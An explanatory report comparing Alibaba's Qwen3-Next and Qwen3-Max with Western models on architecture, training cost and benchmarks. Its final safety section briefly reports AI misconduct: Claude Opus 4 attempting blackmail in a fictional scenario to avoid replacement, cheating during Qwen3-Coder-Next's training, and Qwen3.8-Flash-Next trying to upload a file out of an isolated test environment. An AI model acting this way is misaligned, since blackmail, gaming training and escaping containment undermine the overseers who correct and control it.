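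Qwen3-30B-A3B is a fairer comparison because it is also a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters. Alibaba Cloud said that training Qwen3-Next took "less than 80%" of the GPU hours used for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yet Qwen3-Next was trained on 58% fewer tokens, so each token took nearly twice as much GPU time. Alibaba did not explain this, though communication between 512 experts and immature software are plausible causes. The training saving therefore came from using less data. The architecture helped the model learn more from each token, since it clearly beat Qwen3-30B-A3B on Alibaba's benchmarks after training on less than half as much text.

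*Qwen3-Next Accelerates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a much larger training gain over Qwen3-30B-A3B, 87.7%, which contradicts Alibaba's text. That figure is probably the older model's saving relative to Qwen3-32B. If so, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 12.3% of the dense model's training compute. Qwen3-Next's 9.3% is 76% of that, which is consistent with Alibaba's "less than 80%".

The gains are larger when the model is in use. Alibaba Cloud compared its throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, with that of Qwen3-32B. With 4K tokens of context, Qwen3-Next processed input nearly seven times as fast and generated output nearly four times as fast. Beyond 32K tokens, it did both more than ten times as fast. According to *Qwen3-Next Accelerates*, it generated output at the same speed as Qwen3-30B-A3B after 4,000 tokens of input and three times as fast after 128,000. So the advantage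 over Qwen3-32B on short texts comes from having few active parameters, which Qwen3-30B-A3B also has, and the new attention design increases speed only on long texts. These are all Alibaba's measurements, and Qwen warns that the speed depends heavily on the software that runs the model.

### Quality on long texts and against Gemini

RULER is a set of tests that require a model to find and combine items scattered through a long text. Qwen compared the instruct variant with two earlier Qwen3 instruct models, and the scores are percentages:

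| Text length | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.2 |
| 128K | 96.0 | 93.9 | 89.1 |
| 192K | 94.0 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| 256K | 93.5 | 91.0 | 82.5 |
| 512K | 86.9 | 90.9 | 78.4 |
| 1,000K | 80.3 | 84.5 | 72.8 |

Qwen3-Next beat the 235-billion-parameter model at most of the lengths tested up to 256K, but not at 192K, although Alibaba Cloud said it led throughout that range. Each length had only 260 test items, so gaps of a point or two could be chance. Still, Qwen3-Next kept up with the larger model to 256K with a seventh of the active parameters, and fell behind only on longer texts. Its lead over Qwen3-30B-A3B at 256K is too wide to be chance.

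Alibaba also called the instruct variant generally comparable to Qwen3-235B-A22B. The two were within a point of each other on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and Qwen3-Next led by 56.6 to 51.8 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Qwen3-Next did much worse on some tests of customer-service agents, scoring 57.3 against 74.6 on the retail part of TAU2 and 13.2 against 32.5 on the telecoms part.

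Alibaba's comparison included one Western model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The thinking variant of Qwen3-Next beat it on 18 of 23 benchmarks, with a wide lead on AIME25 (87.8 to 72.0). Gemini won on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (82.8 to 77.2), INCLUDE, a multilingual test (83.9 to 78.9), and three others.

Independent results support that ranking. *Qwen3-Next Accelerates* cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose average of ten benchmarks placed the thinking variant above Gemini 2.5 Flash but below Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. The instruct variant scored above OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and below Kimi K2. Qwen notes that the thinking variant may reason for longer than its predecessor, which would offset part of the reduction in computation per token.

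### The dispute over hybrids

In October 2025, six weeks after Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, MiniMax dropped linear attention from its new model, M2, and used standard attention in every layer. Its earlier models had mixed the two, with one standard attention layer after every seven linear ones, as *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes. The company's head of pretraining explained the change in a blog post (Sun, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*).

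The main one was that the usual benchmarks had failed to reveal the damage. MiniMax's hybrid had looked as good as full attention on them, but at a larger scale it proved clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several facts. The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but Sun could not tell whether those tests would predict performance at a still larger scale, or what other weaknesses remained. The software was also less mature. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors, and developers had yet to make it work well with speculative decoding (the draft-and-check method above) or prefix caching, in which a server reuses earlier work when a new prompt begins with text it has already processed.

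MiniMax later published figures for a different hybrid, in which some layers attend only to a window of recent text. With 128K tokens of context, one RULER score fell from 90 to 72. After further training, the hybrid solved 50.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.7%. These figures are weak evidence about Qwen3-Next, because a sliding window discards old text that Gated DeltaNet would compress. Sun added that MiniMax had converted a model already trained with full attention, which may have been too late to change how it retrieved information. MiniMax's original hybrid is closer to Qwen3-Next, but it had half the share of attention layers, and its linear layers discarded old information at a fixed rate and did not correct what they had stored.

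Some readers concluded that efficient attention was dead. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) replied that MiniMax had not said so. The author's team was building hybrids and had a stake in the answer, but Sun's post supports the reply. According to the post, MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow as texts became longer.

In the same week, Moonshot AI published the opposite result in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its model mixed standard attention with a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, again at a ratio of about 3:1. The refinement gives each channel of the memory its own forgetting rate instead of using one rate for the whole memory. Moonshot trained this 48-billion-parameter hybrid and a full-attention version with an identical recipe, and the hybrid scored higher on every task they evaluated. It needed up to 75% less KV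 cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. This is stronger evidence for the design than Alibaba's comparisons, in which the models differed in size and training data as well as in attention. It doesn't resolve Sun's worry about scale, because MiniMax's problems had appeared only in larger models.

Developers have since solved part of the software problem. Moonshot used the same kind of layer for most of Kimi K3 in July 2026. To support K3, the engineers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, redesigned prefix caching in a way that helps all hybrid models of this kind, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). MiniMax also moved away from full attention. Its M3 model uses sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the text, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

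### From Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba had said at launch that it would refine the architecture for Qwen3.5, and it kept the 3:1 mix as its models grew thirtyfold:

| Model | Released | Gated DeltaNet + attention layers | Total / active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 36 + 12 | 80B / 3B |
| Qwen3.5, largest open model | February 2026 | 45 + 15 | 397B / 17B |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 69 + 23 | 2.4T / 95B |

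All three route each token to 10 of 512 experts plus a shared one. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, found the same layer pattern in two smaller Qwen3.5 models.

Results from the largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, also suggest that a hybrid can retrieve details about as well as a leading Western model. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can retrieve the right one of eight similar items from up to 256K tokens, Qwen reported 92.9 for Qwen3.8-Max, 93.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Alibaba has not published a comparison with a full-attention version of Qwen3.8-Max, so whether that version would reason better remains unknown.

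Later in August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of Qwen4. It keeps 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and changes the other 12, where computation still rose steeply with text length. In those 12 layers, a lightweight index scores the text in groups of four tokens, and attention then reads only the 512 highest-scoring groups, about 2,048 tokens, according to LMSYS. The model still stores the full KV cache, so the change saves computation but not memory. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team's report, compares the model with the largest open Qwen3.5 model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used about a ninth of the training computation, scored higher on eight of 14 benchmarks, and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others.

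## How close did Qwen3-Max come to the best Western models?

Alibaba designed Qwen3-Next to save computation, but it improved Qwen3-Max mainly by using more, and subtitled the launch post "Just Scale it". In September 2025 Qwen3-Max ranked just behind the leaders in a public vote on chatbot answers, but on Epoch AI's broader index it was roughly seven months behind OpenAI's GPT-5. This was partly because Qwen3-Max answered directly, while GPT-5 could reason first.

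### How Alibaba trained it

Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, about as many as the April Qwen3 models, but gave it more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen3-Max kept the standard attention of the April models and did not use Qwen3-Next's Gated DeltaNet layers.

For the experts, Alibaba Cloud named one technique, load balancing over the global batch. A router left to itself tends to pick the same few experts. These then improve faster and get picked even more, while the others learn little. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use:

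penalty = N × (f_1 p_1 + f_2 p_2 + ... + f_N p_N)

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and p_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. The penalty is 1 if all experts are used equally and N if one expert gets everything.

During training, developers spread each batch of text over many chips and commonly calculate the penalty for each chip's few texts, then average the results. Suppose there are two experts and two chips, and one chip has a Python program while the other has a French article. If one expert takes all the Python and the other all the French, the penalty on each chip is 2, the highest possible, and training pushes the experts to share both texts. The global-batch method calculates the penalty over both chips together. Each expert then handles half the tokens and the penalty is 1, so experts can specialise as long as the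 work is divided evenly over the whole batch.

Alibaba Cloud also reported a 30% gain over Qwen2.5-Max in hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The gain is relative (a utilisation of 30% would become 39%), and the post doesn't give either model's value. The time lost to hardware failures fell to a fifth of what it had been. The training error fell without the sudden jumps that can force a team to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

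The usual method of training on long texts splits each text over several chips, which must then exchange data. Alibaba's ChunkFlow instead cuts up long texts and packs short ones together to make pieces of equal size. It processed text three times as fast, and the team could train with contexts of a million tokens. The API accepted only about a quarter of that.

### Alibaba's scores and its choice of rivals

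Alibaba Cloud reported that the finished instruct version of Qwen3-Max scored 69.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 74.8 on Tau2-Bench, a customer-service test where it beat Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The comparison with Opus 4 favored Qwen3-Max. McGuinness noted that Alibaba had used Opus 4 in its non-thinking mode, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.1 in August. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3-Max generally scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*.

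Qwen3-Max's SWE-bench score is hard to compare with GPT-5's because outside testers' results for GPT-5 are about 11 points apart. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* profile lists 74%, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured 63%. Alibaba's figure of 69.6% for Qwen3-Max falls between them. CAISI attributes its lower scores to differences in the system prompt, the scaffold and the number of tokens it lets a model use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a basic scaffold.

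Alibaba's other main evidence was the Text Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The preview version of Qwen3-Max came third, ahead of GPT-5-Chat. The Decoder described GPT-5-Chat as a variant with reasoning set to low, so this was not a win over GPT-5 at its best. McGuinness gave Qwen3-Max's score as 1430 and the leaders' as 1454. On the Arena's scale, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, so users only slightly preferred the leaders. But voters judge whether they like an answer and may not notice errors in it.

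### Seven months behind GPT-5, roughly

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max a score of 142, which ranked it 13th of 139 models at release. The table compares Qwen3-Max with Alibaba's open 235-billion-parameter model of July 2025, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.

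| Test | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 142 | 143 | 143 | 150 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73% | 80% | 71% | 86% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 73% | 87% | 67% | 91% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 49% | 40% | 13% | – |
| Vending-Bench 2 (money at the end) | $72 | $11 | $459 | – |

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Qwen3-Max lost most of its money, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a little. The best model now ends with $16,843. Qwen3-Max's result is poor for a model that Alibaba advertised for its skill as an agent, and it suggests that a high score on short customer-service tasks is weak evidence of how well a model can manage a long task.

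Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the eight-point gap between Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 amounts to about seven months (8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9). This estimate is rough. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with a 90% range of 140.5 to 157.8. A score of 143.8 would shorten the lag to five months. The top of the range is far above GPT-5, but the individual scores make it hard to believe that the two models were equal.

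Comparing release dates gives a similar result. In the same data, Qwen3-Max scores between OpenAI's o1 (142.7), released in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), released in March 2025. It came out nine months after o1 and six months after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

CAISI later estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. It also showed that the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which were never published.

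### What thinking adds

Qwen3-Max scored a point below the July model, which is less than a quarter of its size, because the two worked in different modes. The July model in the table is evidently the thinking variant, which scored 144.8 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, compared with 139.0 for the instruct variant. Thinking therefore added almost six points, or about five months of progress at the frontier. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* reports Alibaba's own GPQA scores as 81.1 for the thinking variant and 77.5 for the instruct variant.

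Qwen3-Max scored almost five points higher than the smaller model's instruct variant, so the extra parameters helped nearly as much as thinking had helped the smaller model. They also seem to have improved factual recall, since Qwen3-Max beat even the thinking variant on SimpleQA Verified. It scored lower than that variant on mathematics and science, where working through a problem matters more. McGuinness described Qwen3-Max as apparently the most advanced non-thinking model yet. Epoch AI's data are consistent with this, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, also non-thinking models, both scored below 138.

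Artificial Analysis also scored the two models closely, but their order changed between versions of its index. In 2025 the index placed Qwen3-Max just behind the smaller July thinking variant, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*. In the 2026 version, Qwen3-Max scores 31 and the July variant 29, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis dropped tests of competition mathematics and programming and added tests of practical work and factual knowledge, which probably favoured Qwen3-Max.

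### The perfect mathematics scores

At the launch, Alibaba Cloud also announced that the unfinished Qwen3-Max-Thinking had scored 100% on AIME 25 and HMMT, two American mathematics competitions for school students. According to The Decoder, this matched GPT-5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

The model could write and run programs in a code interpreter, which turns some competition problems into a search through all possible cases. It also made several attempts at each problem in parallel and chose among them. Suppose a model gets a problem right 70% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and gives the most common answer, it will be right at least 84% of the time. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. Alibaba did not say how many attempts it used. The scores show what the model could do with a lot of computation, not what a customer would get from one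 request.

They also could not distinguish between the leading models. On GPQA, where no model had reached the maximum score, Alibaba reported 85.4 for the unfinished model, and McGuinness reports 89.4 for GPT-5.

### The version released in January 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 26 January 2026, as Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) reported. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had newer models. Alibaba Cloud published scores on 19 benchmarks and called the model comparable to all three companies' best. These are some of them:

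| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| Tau2-Bench | 82.1 | 80.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Vita Bench (tool use) | 40.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking came first on four of the 19 benchmarks, and each of the three Western models beat it more often than it beat them. Many of the gaps were small, so "comparable" is defensible for exam questions, but less so for agent tasks, given how far it trailed Claude Opus 4.5 on Vita Bench.

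Alibaba also offered a heavy mode that uses more computation. Parallel attempts tend to repeat the same reasoning, so the heavy mode makes fewer of them and works in rounds. After each round the model records its main conclusions, so that in the next it can skip what it has settled and focus on what is still uncertain. The heavy mode scored 92.8 on GPQA, against 90.3 for ordinary parallel attempts with about the same number of tokens. Alibaba Cloud said the heavy mode surpassed Gemini 3 Pro on key reasoning benchmarks. On GPQA it led by 0.9 points, but without the heavy mode Qwen3-Max-Thinking was 4.5 points behind Gemini 3 Pro.

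Qwen3-Max did less well in independent testing. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gave the model 40 on its index, up from 32 for a preview version, while GPT-5.2 scored 51, Claude Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48. Three Chinese models that developers could download, unlike Qwen3-Max, also scored higher, with Kimi K2.5 at 47 and DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 at 42 each. Part of the improvement over the preview came from longer reasoning, since the finished model generated 86 million tokens to complete the tests and the preview only 30 million. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises made-up ones, the finished model scored −34, well below Kimi K2.5's −11.

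### The gap in late 2026

Alibaba has since come closer to the frontier. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, scored 156.4 points, six fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June. Its lag was about five months, compared with seven in 2025, but that difference is within the margin of error, and Qwen3.8-Max reasons by default while Qwen3-Max did not. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published in November, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. Its coding results were also uneven. Stan cites 75.7 on DeepSWE, just above Opus 5.5's 74.2, but 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 67.2.

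### Safety evidence

None of the launch posts for Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-Max contains a safety evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic published long system cards with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, describing how they had tested the models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Anthropic reported, for example, that Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario where the model was about to be replaced. It also explained why it had added stronger safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5's thinking version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and taking corresponding precautions. System cards are written by the developers themselves and don't prove that a model is safe, but they give outsiders specific claims to check.

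Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of small open models that classify prompts and answers by risk, in the same week as Qwen3-Max. Developers can use them to filter a larger model's inputs and outputs. Their release does not show how Qwen3-Max behaves without a filter.

In December 2025, CAISI published a censorship test that included Qwen3-Next. CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and measured how often each model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Its written findings focus on Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI called DeepSeek's R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which implies that Qwen3-Next was less censored. The test covered only political bias, so it does not show whether a model would help with an attack or act against its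 user's wishes.

There is more evidence of that second kind about the successors, such as the cheating during Qwen3-Coder-Next's training. Stan reported that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the next month, it said it had added training to reduce the risk of the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
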